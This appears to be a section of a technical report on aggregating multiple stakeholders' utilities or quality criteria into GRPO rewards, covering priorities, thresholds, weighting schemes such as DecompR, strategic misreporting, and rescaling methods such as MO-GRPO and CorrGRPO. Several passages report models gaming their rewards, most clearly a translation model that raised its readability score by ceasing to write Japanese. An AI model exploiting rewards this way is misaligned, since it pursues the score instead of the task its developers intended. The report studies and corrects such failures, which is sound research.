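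If the judge uses whole-number scores from 1 to 10, a single reward can reproduce strict priority exactly. For three travellers in the order A, B, C, that reward is 100a + 10b + c, a weighted sum in which A has about 90 per cent of the weight, B 9 per cent and C 1 per cent. When all the candidates tie on A's score, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the differences in B's score, so they affect the update as strongly as differences in A's score otherwise would. But a one-point error in A's score breaks the tie and outweighs everything B and C could gain, so strict priority needs A's score to be almost free of noise.

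Researchers who want strict priorities among quality criteria often avoid a single reward. *SPA* (2025) puts harmlessness before helpfulness. It considers it infeasible to optimise harmlessness fully before starting on helpfulness, so it approximates the ordering by training on pairs of answers in which one is preferable on both measures. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the model learn from specialist teacher models. Each response receives a correction from one teacher, which the method filters against the higher priorities.

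A reward that builds priorities into one number can easily lose monotonicity, so that meeting more criteria lowers the reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to write research proposals, which a judge checks against five primary and four secondary criteria. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all criteria it meets. A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria therefore scores 7, while one that meets all nine criteria scores 5.

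| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward under the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

A perfect proposal therefore earns less than one that fails two primary criteria. The trained model still improved on most criteria. The flaw may rarely have mattered, because the untrained model's first drafts met only about one primary criterion on average, and its revised drafts met fewer than three. It would matter more as the model got better. Adding a bonus of at least four points for passing the threshold would restore monotonicity.

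### Thresholds

A threshold rule can be monotone and still make the reward jump. In *CONCUR* (2026), a primary score, such as the share of tests a program passes, limits the reward for a secondary score, such as brevity. When the primary score is below 0.5, the secondary reward cannot exceed it. From 0.5 upwards, there is no limit. If the secondary score is 1, raising the primary score from 0.49 to 0.50 raises the secondary reward from 0.49 to 1.

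Near such a jump, a tiny error can change the reward a lot. Suppose a developer uses the mean utility as the reward but gives zero to any plan that leaves someone below 0.50. If A's true utility is 0.55 and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, errors in A's score alone will give an acceptable plan zero about 16 per cent of the time.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, in experiments with quality criteria, a model stopped exploiting its secondary rewards once those rewards depended on a correct answer. This gate worked because partially correct answers earned some credit. If almost every answer scores zero on the primary measure, the gate blocks the secondary rewards and the model has nothing to learn from. A gate on one traveller's needs would have the same problem if none of the sampled plans met them.

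*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared hard thresholds with multiplying the task reward by a length factor. The thresholds led to lower task rewards and overly short responses, which the paper attributes to unstable optimisation. Multiplication matched ordinary GRPO on the task and shortened responses, because the length factor's influence grew gradually with the task reward.

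Thresholds also discard differences between responses. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a judge's scores on separate criteria to rank groups of responses. With the raw scores, the ranking was entirely correct for 75 per cent of groups on one dataset. When they first reduced each score to pass or fail, the figure fell to 31 per cent. Many of these failures were ties, which the measure counts as errors. In GRPO, tied responses receive the same advantage. This is less harmful than reversing their order, but it gives the model no signal about which is better.

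A hard gate therefore best suits requirements that a program or judge can check almost without error, such as whether an itinerary includes a hike. For estimated satisfaction, it is safer to use a threshold that changes the slope of the reward without a jump, as the Inada transformation does. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) similarly uses welfare functions that combine concern for the worst-off with concern for the total. It proves that these functions are continuous but shows that some transfers from a better-off person to a worse-off one can lower their value, so a continuous threshold rule still needs a separate check for fairness.

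## How can weights be fixed before any response is scored?

A developer can remove weight drift by choosing one list of weights for each prompt before the judge sees any candidate response. GRPO then compares all the candidates under the same weighted sum, which is also monotone and continuous. The weights can still change with the stakeholders from prompt to prompt, so the developer needs a rule for setting them.

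Even simple rules for setting weights give different results for the three travellers. In this example, invented for this report, B speaks for a family of three with identical tastes, and A organises the trip and has twice the authority of B or C.

| Source of the weights | A | B | C | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.717 | 0.683 |
| Population shares | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.810 | 0.690 |
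| Authority | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.638 | 0.675 |

### Equal shares and population shares

Weighting stakeholders equally requires only a list of them, but someone has to decide whether B's family counts as one stakeholder or three. That decision can change the weights a lot. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written feedback on proposed US regulations, gives equal weight to the claims of several kinds of simulated commenter. If each kind counted in proportion to its share of real commenters, private individuals would get about 60 per cent of the weight.

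Weighting groups by their population shares does not produce proportional outcomes. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two groups of almost equal size that want opposite responses. Standard training on their pooled comparisons produces a policy that always gives the slightly larger group its favourite. The researchers instead want the probability of each group's favourite response to be proportional to the group's share of the population. Picking a person at random and following that person's first choice would achieve this exactly, but pairwise comparisons alone don't always reveal how large each group is, so their algorithm works out which group sizes are compatible with the comparisons. Proportionality suits an assistant that answers the same population many times. For a single decision, such as planning one trip, it amounts to a lottery, which the losers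 may not find fair.

The number of people is also a poor guide to influence when the utilities come from human ratings and each person rates only some of the responses. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated an organiser who chooses which responses each person rates. In one test, 104 people each judged whether three chatbot responses were unsafe. The organiser used their past judgments to predict who would object to which responses, then assigned the responses to get as many "unsafe" verdicts as possible. Everyone judged honestly, and neither the workloads nor the gender balance changed. A model trained on these verdicts flagged 72 per cent of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16 per cent when the assignment ignored past judgments. On another split of the same data, the share rose only from 0 to 5 per cent. This problem does not arise when a judge scores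 every plan for every traveller.

### Authority and designated priorities

In a workplace, weights can follow rank. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, give user k the weight

wₖ = φ(αₖ) / [φ(α₁) + … + φ(αₙ)],

where αₖ is the user's authority level and φ is an increasing function. If A has level 8 and the others have level 4, a linear φ gives A half the weight, while squaring the levels gives A two thirds. An organisation chart therefore settles the order of the weights but not their size. The core goals of the highest-ranking user act as hard constraints, so the weights only govern what is left to decide. Software outside the language model applies these rules while the system runs, and the method involves no training.

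Rank is a reasonable basis for weights when the stakeholders belong to one organisation. In a test scenario from Yang and colleagues, a chief executive orders a halt to developing new models while an engineer asks to continue, and the executive's instruction should prevail. Rank can't set the weights for three friends on holiday, because they have no comparable hierarchy.

Developers can also give priority to a group for reasons specific to the application. Ding and colleagues give the example of a tutoring assistant for guided practice, which might give more weight to students who prefer guiding questions to short answers. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. The developer multiplies the weights of the priority group by a chosen factor, then scales all the weights to add up to 1. Ding and colleagues study how to divide a budget of human labels, and they prove that in this setting, suitable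 weights can meet any set of minimum standards for the groups that is achievable within the budget.

That guarantee does not extend to choosing one finished plan. Suppose three plans give two people utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), and each person must get at least 0.40. Only the third plan meets that minimum, but no fixed weights give it the highest score, because one of the other plans always scores at least 0.50. A minimum like this has to be a constraint on the plans or part of a nonlinear rule.

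A formula can combine several reasons for giving one group more weight than another. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, computes weights for seven groups, including regulators, technical experts and affected communities. The inputs include each group's expertise and how much the group is affected. Someone still has to choose how much a point of expertise counts relative to a point of impact, and that choice largely determines whether experts or affected communities have more say.

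### Weights learned from data

Some methods learn how much to trust each person who supplies feedback. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that existing ones mostly assume people report honestly. Learned weights make sense when people are estimating a fact, such as how congested a road is, because some are more accurate than others. But a traveller who prefers quiet places isn't more or less accurate than one who prefers crowds. Weights trained on past groups' decisions could reproduce the influence of whoever argued most forcefully. Developers also learn weights for quality criteria, and can use ratings of overall quality as the target.

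Raising a component's weight may not improve that component, however the weight was chosen. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several rewards for training language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows. The components were quality criteria, not people. A reward that put 60 per cent of its weight on correct syntax led to a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 for the baseline reward. The paper attributes the drop to the policy settling into a narrow range of poor outputs. A developer who gives a traveller more weight should therefore check that the trained model serves that traveller better.

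### How DecompR computes weights from the prompt

Zheng and colleagues propose a method called DecompR, which bases the weights on what each person asks for. It has five steps:

1. A parser reads the request and the travellers' profiles. It lists each person's hard requirements and soft preferences, and the conflicts between people.
2. Fixed rules turn each list into a difficulty score, dᵢ = (sum of α over hard requirements) + γ × (sum of α over soft preferences) + βsᵢ. Here α measures how restrictive a requirement is, sᵢ measures person i's conflicts with the others, and γ and β are discounts between 0 and 1.
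3. The scores become weights through wᵢ = exp(dᵢ/τ) / [exp(d₁/τ) + … + exp(dₙ/τ)]. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. A very high temperature makes them nearly equal, and a very low one gives almost everything to the person with the highest difficulty.
4. For each candidate plan, an evaluator scores one traveller at a time, using only the plan and that traveller's profile. Travel tools check facts, a program checks constraints, and a language model judges the soft preferences. A more subjective checklist makes up at most 20 per cent of the score.
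5. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores.

The first two steps and the weights depend only on the prompt, so they are computed once, before any plan exists. The symbols γ and τ here are unrelated to those in earlier formulas.

In the paper's toy example, γ is 0.5 and τ is 2. Its difficulty scores follow if every requirement has a restrictiveness of 1 and there are no conflicts to add.

| Traveller | Hard requirements | Soft preferences | Difficulty d | exp(d/2) | Weight |
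|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 5 | 12.18 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.09 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4.48 | 0.24 |

Plan P gives A only 0.40, so its reward falls from 0.72 under equal weights to 0.55. Zheng and colleagues intend this drop, since equal weights hide how badly the plan serves A. They don't score a second plan, but the same weights give plan Q a reward of 0.67, so Q replaces P as the preferred plan. In the group with plans S and T, P's advantage falls from 0.95 to −0.06 and Q's rises from 0.68 to 1.15. GRPO would then slightly discourage P, the plan it reinforced most under equal weights.

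Q wins at any temperature τ below about 10, so this choice doesn't depend much on the temperature. At τ = 5, the value used in training, the weights are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, and Q wins by 0.676 to 0.643.

### The bargaining idea and the proxy

The weights are based on an idea from bargaining theory. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed measuring each party's gain from an agreement as a share of the most that party could have gained. Their solution is the best agreement at which these shares are equal. Zheng and colleagues draw on this to define a person's sacrifice as the utility they would get from a plan made for them alone, minus the utility they get from a shared plan. People who sacrifice more should get more weight.

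In the toy example, plan P gives travellers A, B and C 50, 97 and 89 per cent of the utility each could have had from a solo plan, which implies solo utilities of about 0.80, 0.98 and 0.90. Plan Q would give them 81, 71 and 78 per cent, which is much closer to equality, so the bargaining idea supports Q in this case.

DecompR never computes the sacrifice, because making solo and shared reference plans for every query would take too many resources. It uses the difficulty score as a proxy, but the two can differ. A traveller who needs step-free hotels and vegetarian food has several hard requirements, but gives up nothing if the others are happy with the same arrangements. Someone whose only wish is to see the sea gives up almost everything if the rest of the group wants mountains. The conflict term reduces this mismatch, but it always counts for less than its full value. Zheng and colleagues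 acknowledge that the weights may be only approximate, and they don't report a comparison between difficulty scores and measured sacrifices.

A weighted sum also lacks the equalising property of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so it keeps rewarding gains to A even when A is already better off than everyone else. Under the toy weights, a gain of 0.095 for A would offset a fall in B's utility from 0.70 to zero. DecompR protects people with many requirements, who may not be the people a given plan serves worst. A developer who wants both kinds of protection could put the same weights into a power mean with an exponent below 1.

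### Is the reward more stable?

Zheng and colleagues applied DecompR's weights to the per-traveller scores from their rewording experiment. With τ = 5, the variance grew by a factor of 1.18 from two to eight travellers, compared with 1.58 under the judge's weights.

Equal weights do about as well on this measure, with a growth factor of 1.20, and usually give a lower variance. DecompR's variance was 0.64 for two travellers, 0.88 for five and 0.75 for eight, which is 0.03 to 0.05 higher than with equal weights. DecompR had the lower variance only for groups of three. DecompR's growth factor is slightly smaller mainly because its variance starts higher. For five travellers, the judge's own weights also gave a variance of 0.88.

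As with the judge's weights, errors in the travellers' scores probably cancel less when the weights are unequal. DecompR's weights are therefore justified only if they are fairer than equal weights or lead to better plans.

### Training a model with DecompR

To test the quality of the plans, the researchers trained a version of Qwen3, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it first on example solutions from a larger model and then with GRPO on 6,000 group-travel queries. Separate runs used DecompR, direct scoring, the rubric and the checklist as the reward. They kept the best version from the first 400 steps of each run and tested it three times on 650 new tasks.

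The tasks come from a benchmark that Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GroupTravelBench*, built from real user profiles, places and ticket prices. Five of its authors also worked on DecompR. The model chats with a group of simulated travellers who reveal little unless asked. It has to find out what they want, suggest compromises and produce one itinerary. About 77 per cent of the tasks contain at least one conflict between travellers. The comparison uses three of the benchmark's measures:

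- Group utility is the travellers' average number of points. Meeting a strong preference earns 2 points and meeting a weak one earns 1, while violations cost the same amounts. Splitting the group up incurs a penalty.
- Group fairness is 100 times the lowest traveller's points divided by the highest traveller's.
- Preference completeness is the percentage of the travellers' preferences that the model discovered.

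| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness | Preference completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.82 | 19 |
| Direct | 6.50 | 46.42 | 18 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 | 18 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 | 17 |
| No reinforcement learning | 6.17 | 48.11 | 18 |

All four rewards raised group utility, but only DecompR also raised fairness. Group utility has no fixed maximum, so other models' scores give a better sense of scale. Cheng and colleagues report 7.21 for GPT-5.1 and 10.47 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, neither of which was trained specifically for these tasks.

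Zheng and colleagues say DecompR's advantage grows with task difficulty. They connect this to their theory, in which drift is most harmful when utilities are widely dispersed. The breakdown supports the claim for only one of the two main measures.

| DecompR's advantage over direct scoring | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group utility | 0.60 (11%) | 0.67 (10%) | 0.43 (6%) |
| Group fairness | 1.58 (3%) | 4.38 (10%) | 4.02 (11%) |

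The utility advantage shrinks on hard tasks. The fairness advantage is slightly smaller in points on hard tasks than on medium ones, but it is larger as a percentage because the baseline, the directly trained model, has lower fairness on hard tasks.

### Do the weights deserve the credit?

The training results don't show that the weights caused the improvement, because DecompR differs from direct scoring in more than its fixed weights. It also scores travellers separately, checks facts with tools and checks constraints with a program. The experiments didn't include a policy trained on the same separate scores with equal weights. Such a policy might have done just as well, since scoring the travellers separately accounted for most of the reduction in variance in the earlier experiment. Testing this would only require changing the weights in the last step.

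The benchmark may also favour DecompR's weights. Group utility is the plain average of the travellers' points, and a traveller with a longer list of preferences can earn more points. In the toy example, A could earn up to 10 points, B up to 2 and C up to 6. If a traveller's utility is the share of possible points that the plan earns, averaging the points ranks plans as weights of 0.56, 0.11 and 0.33 on those utilities would, which are close to DecompR's 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The higher group utility may therefore arise partly because the reward and the benchmark give more weight to the same travellers. The size of this effect depends on how much the benchmark's preference lists differ in length.

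The fairness measure also depends on the length of the preference lists. If a plan met every preference of all three travellers, the lowest score would be 2 points and the highest 10, for a fairness of only 20. The benchmark also scores each itinerary against the travellers' preferences after any compromises they accepted, so a preference that someone agreed to give up no longer counts as a loss, although DecompR is meant to account for such sacrifices.

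Zheng and colleagues leave out another of the benchmark's measures, plan validity, which requires an itinerary to pass nine checks, including ones on transport, lodging and timing. None of the nine models Cheng and colleagues tested passed on more than 12 per cent of tasks, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model passed on 1 per cent. DecompR's higher scores could therefore come mostly from itineraries that are unworkable.

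Random variation in the benchmark is unlikely to explain the 0.57 gap in group utility between DecompR and direct scoring. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the benchmark with four models, the standard deviation of group utility was at most 0.17. Repeating the benchmark doesn't measure how much the result would change if the model were retrained, and the paper gives no figures for that.

### Gaining weight by listing more requirements

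DecompR gives people a reason to exaggerate because each additional hard requirement raises their weight. The following calculations are original to this report. They use the toy example and assume that each hard requirement adds 1 to the difficulty score and that the travellers' utilities stay the same.

Traveller B prefers plan P, but Q wins when everyone is honest. If B invents four hard requirements that P meets, B's difficulty rises from 1 to 5 and B's weight from 0.09 to 0.42. Plan P then wins by 0.694 to 0.679. With τ = 5, three invented requirements are enough. At a higher temperature, each requirement has less effect on B's weight, but the gap between the two plans is also smaller when everyone is honest.

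The method doesn't limit how many extra requirements a stakeholder can add. If B added ten, with τ = 2, B would have 94 per cent of the weight. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the weights don't change, because they depend only on differences in difficulty. But a stakeholder who stays honest while others exaggerate loses weight. If A and B each add four requirements and C adds none, C's weight drops from 0.24 to 0.04.

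The restrictiveness score offers some protection, since a requirement that almost any plan would meet should add little. But B can still choose requirements that sound restrictive and that P satisfies. These might also lower B's estimated utility under Q, which would help B further.

Simulated travellers in a training set have no motive to lie, but real users might if the trained model has learned to favour people with long lists of firm demands. Users who noticed this could get better treatment by describing every wish as essential, and changing the reward weights would not correct it unless the developer also retrained the model.

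### Rules that reward honesty

Fixing the weights does not prevent people from misreporting their utilities. Suppose a system adds up the scores the travellers report, with equal weights. P beats Q by 2.15 to 2.05, but A can make Q win by reporting 0.25 for P instead of 0.40.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study this problem for groups that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The researchers prove that honest reporting is usually not a group's best strategy when training maximises the weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A group can gain by overstating its size or by scoring its least favourite responses below their true value to the group.

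Their solution is to charge each group for the loss it causes the others. This makes the system incentive-compatible: honesty is every group's best strategy, whatever the others report. Each group pays the total utility the others could have had without it, minus the total they get with it. In the travel example, A's false report changes the choice from P to Q, which lowers the combined utility of B and C from 1.75 to 1.40. A would therefore have to pay 0.35 for a gain of 0.25. If A reports honestly, it pays nothing. B's honest report changes the choice from Q to P, so B pays 0.15, but it still gains overall.

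Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Meta's Llama-2 7B, with quality criteria standing in for the groups' preferences. In one test, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. Groups gained from both forms of misreporting when there were no charges, but did best by reporting honestly when charges applied. Calculating the exact payments requires an extra training run for each group, although the researchers suggest approximations that need less computation. The method adds up utilities, so it does not work for the Nash product or the minimum. It also requires stakeholders who can be charged, which is plausible for departments of a company but awkward for friends on a trip.

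Without payments, fully preventing misreporting can greatly reduce average welfare. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest person can make the policy from an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. It also proves that if honesty is always the best strategy for each of k people, the policy's average welfare can be as low as 1/k of the best possible, or a third for three travellers. The proof uses a classic voting result that the only rules meeting this honesty condition follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

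Medians partly solve this problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains that averaging can tempt people to misstate their judgments, whereas nobody can pull a median towards their own estimate by exaggerating. If three travellers want to spend 300, 500 and 700 euros, the mean and median are both 500. The third traveller can raise the mean to 700 by asking for 1,300, but the median stays at 500.

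Kleine Buening and colleagues use this property by learning how much each person values each feature of a response and taking the median for each feature. Under restrictive assumptions about the available policies, people gain little by lying. But part of the loss in welfare shrinks only as the number of people grows, so the method suits a large population better than a group of three. Taking the median of the travellers' utilities instead would give P 0.80 and Q 0.70, and A's low score under P would have no effect, so it would not be a good substitute.

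A developer can also limit the effect of misreporting. Kim and colleagues cap the probability that a group can secure its favourite response by misreporting, and the cap depends on the group's share of the population. DecompR could similarly use a maximum difficulty score. With a maximum of 3 in the toy example, the weights for honest reports are 0.42 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.42 for C, and Q still wins by 0.679 to 0.654. By exaggerating, B could at most make everyone's weights equal, but that would still make P win. The maximum also has a drawback when everyone is honest, because A's four hard requirements no longer count for more than C's two.

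## What happens when scores are rescaled against the other sampled responses?

Fixing the weights in advance removes drift, but equal weights still don't give the travellers equal influence on training. When their utilities are summed, the traveller whose utility varies most across the candidate plans usually determines the ranking. If A gets 0.60 from one plan and 0.62 from another, while B gets 0.80 and 0.30, the sum favours the first plan, as B does.

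Several methods therefore rescale each reward component against the other responses sampled for the same prompt. Except where noted, the experiments described here combined quality criteria rather than people's utilities. The worked examples with travellers and small groups of responses are original to this report.

### Effective weights

Suppose the algorithm takes component k, subtracts its mean mₖ within the group, divides by its standard deviation σₖ within the group, and adds up the results with weights wₖ. Response y then scores

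Σ wₖ[uₖ(y) − mₖ]/σₖ.

When we subtract the score of another response z in the same group, the means cancel:

Σ (wₖ/σₖ)[uₖ(y) − uₖ(z)].

The ranking is therefore the same as under an ordinary weighted sum with effective weights wₖ/σₖ, so a component that varies half as much gets twice the weight.

For the group of plans P, Q, S and T, with the effective weights scaled to add up to one, this gives:

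| Traveller | Standard deviation | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.114 | 0.333 | 0.426 |
| B | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.148 | 0.333 | 0.328 |

The plain sum favours P, but after rescaling Q wins by 1.90 to 1.65. A prefers Q, and rescaling gives A more weight because A's utilities vary least, even though nobody decided that A should count for more.

### When one component drowns out the others

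Standard GRPO adds the components and then standardises the total, so components with a larger spread have more influence on the advantages. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures a component's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For unrelated components in a very large group, this correlation is σₖ/σ, where σₖ is the component's standard deviation and σ is the total's. If two components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

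MO-GRPO reverses the order by standardising each component within the group before adding the results with equal weights. If the K components are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage becomes 1/√K, or 0.71 for two components.

Rescaling corrects for differences in spread, but related components still have unequal influence, and a stakeholder with minority preferences can still be outweighed. In the travel group, rescaling raises the correlation of A's utility with the advantage from 0.37 to 0.51, but the correlation is still 0.84 for B and 0.95 for C. B and C rank the four plans almost identically, so together they outweigh A.

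Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by not writing Japanese at all. Its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A language model used as a judge chose the GRPO model's translations over the untrained model's 35.6 per cent of the time. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, and the judge chose the trained model's translations 68.8 per cent of the time.

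Much of this benefit came from stopping the model from gaining reward by writing in the wrong language. For translation into Chinese, 68.7 per cent of the GRPO-trained model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6 per cent under MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for using the wrong language, the gap in preference rates shrank from 38.5 points to 2.5.

Rescaling within each group may not be necessary. The researchers also estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed during training. This prevented the exploit too, although MO-GRPO did slightly better. They conclude that using a reasonable reward scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. However, fixed scales require suitable data in advance, and the right scale differed between types of text.

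In a third test, where a quality reward favoured long answers and a second reward penalised them, MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for conflicting goals. It also means that balancing the components can leave little for the model to learn.

### Different rewards with the same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that GRPO can give a response the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or two. Suppose two responses are each scored 0 or 1 on two criteria, and the first response meets neither. If the second meets one criterion, GRPO gives the two responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (the researchers use the standard deviation that divides by one less than the group's size). If the second meets both criteria, the advantages are the same.

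GDPO has three steps:

1. It standardises each component within the group, as MO-GRPO does.
2. It multiplies each standardised component by its weight and adds them up.
3. It standardises these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more components doesn't make the updates larger.

Before the third step, a response that meets one more criterion than its rival gets 0.71, and one that meets two more gets 1.41. The third step doesn't change the order of responses to the same prompt.

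The researchers trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, rewarding correct calls and correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correct formatting, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent under GRPO. They also trained a small DeepSeek model on mathematics, rewarding correct answers and responses within 4,000 tokens. On a set of hard competition problems, the model trained with GDPO solved 29.4 per cent and exceeded the limit 6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 23.1 and 10.8 per cent under GRPO. Before this training, the model had solved 29.8 per cent but had almost always exceeded the limit. Both methods therefore made responses shorter, but GDPO reduced accuracy only slightly, while GRPO reduced it by 6.7 percentage points.

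The experiments leave some doubt about why GDPO works. Liu and colleagues tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This version distinguishes meeting one extra criterion from meeting two, but its formatting score in the tool-calling test was 0 per cent. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3, while the formatting reward ranged only from 0 to 1. GDPO may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the correctness reward from outweighing the formatting reward, which is the problem MO-GRPO addresses.

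Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extend the argument to continuous rewards, using image captions scored for precision, coverage and language. They prove that a summed reward cannot distinguish responses with equal totals, whereas standardising each score separately before adding them generally can. But the second method still ranks responses by a weighted sum, with weights set by the group's standard deviations, so it can also tie responses whose scores differ.

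Rescaling also doesn't ensure that stated weights have their intended effect. In the mathematics test, staying within the length limit was much easier than answering correctly. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to the competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better, and it made the effects of later weight changes more predictable.

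### Changing only the size of the update

CorrGRPO leaves the ranking alone. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the total reward minus its group mean, as in GRPO, but divide it by

√(Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ),

where ρₖₗ is the correlation between components k and l within the group, and each component's correlation with itself is 1. In GRPO, the corresponding sum contains covariances, so a component with a large spread dominates it. Correlations have no units, which means that every component that varies counts equally in the denominator. If two components are exact copies, the larger denominator stops the duplicate from doubling the advantage.

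All the responses in a group share this denominator, so CorrGRPO only changes how strongly the group affects training compared with other groups. For the four plans, the methods give these results:

| Plan | GRPO | MO-GRPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.15 |
| Q | 0.68 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| S | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| T | −1.63 | −3.83 | −0.26 |

GDPO would take the MO-GRPO column and rescale it using the rest of the batch.

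Hu and colleagues trained models to write programs, using seven rewards for properties such as passing the tests and running quickly. Across four benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 47.3 per cent of problems when trained with GRPO, 48.9 with GDPO and 51.5 with CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average at the three smaller model sizes. For models that call tools, CorrGRPO raised the share of entirely correct calls on the main test by 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO, but that test used only 80 held-out examples.

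A third experiment rewarded agents for completing a user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. CorrGRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's combined score for both goals from 60.1 to 89.6 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.6 per cent with CorrGRPO, slightly below the 80.3 per cent it scored with GRPO.

CorrGRPO ranks the responses in each group exactly as GRPO does, so its gains must come from how much each group contributes to the update, not from rebalancing the components. Part of the benefit that other papers attribute to rebalancing could have the same source. However, adding CorrGRPO's denominator to GDPO reduced the coding average from 48.9 to 48.2 per cent.

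### A third response can reverse the ranking of two others

Under GRPO with a summed reward, the other sampled responses affect the size of a response's advantage but never the order of two responses. If the components are standardised separately, the other responses can change that order too.

Take two responses with scores of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5) on two equally weighted components. The first has the higher sum, 1.0 against 0.9. Now add a third response to the group and standardise each component:

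| Third response | Effective weights | First response | Second response | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.0) | 0.73, 0.27 | 1.69 | −0.30 | First |
| (0.0, 0.45) | 0.14, 0.86 | −0.16 | 1.49 | Second |

The third response comes last both times, but it determines which of the others wins. Its score of 0.0 on one component increases that component's standard deviation, which lowers the component's effective weight. The first response wins only when the first component has more than a third of the weight.

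In social choice theory, a rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives if its ranking of two options never depends on a third. Rescaling within the group violates this condition. For example, if each component is one traveller's utility, an absurd itinerary that is terrible for traveller A reduces A's influence on the choice between two sensible ones.

Under rescaling, raising one of a response's scores never lowers its own total, but it can drop the response below another one. Suppose three responses score (0.40, 0.60), (0.60, 0.20) and (0.54, 0.40). After rescaling, the first response's total is −0.13 and the second's is −0.19, so the first ranks higher. If the first response's second score rises from 0.60 to 1.00, its total rises to 0.02, but the second response's total rises to 0.05 and overtakes it. The higher score widens the spread of the second component, so the second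 response's low score there counts less against it.

Larger groups make such reversals less common. If scores are normally distributed, the measured standard deviation typically differs from its long-run value by about a quarter with eight responses and a little under a fifth with sixteen. Both errors are larger than the 5 to 11 per cent by which an LLM judge's weights fluctuated in the travel experiment. But a judge can change its weights from one plan to the next, whereas rescaling applies the same effective weights to every response in a group.

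### When a small spread is mostly noise

Dividing by the standard deviation treats all variation as meaningful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the reward as a true value plus an error, so that the measured variance is approximately

Var(true values) + Var(errors).

After division by the standard deviation, every group's scores have a variance of 1, however much of the original variance came from the judge's errors. Suppose those errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. They make up 15 per cent of the variance if the true values have a standard deviation of 0.12, and 86 per cent if the true values have a standard deviation of only 0.02. GRPO produces advantages of the usual size in both cases.

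Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on open-ended requests, using a learned reward model whose scores are continuous and noisy. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent on a standard test, and from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent on a set of creative writing prompts. Removing it had little effect in mathematics, where a program marked answers right or wrong. In a related mathematical result, *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt.

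The problem is worst when all the responses fail at the main task. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that rarely succeed and receive a small extra reward at each step. When every attempt in a group fails, only this extra reward varies, and dividing by its small standard deviation makes it affect training as strongly as a real success. The extra reward made training collapse when this division was used and was harmless otherwise.

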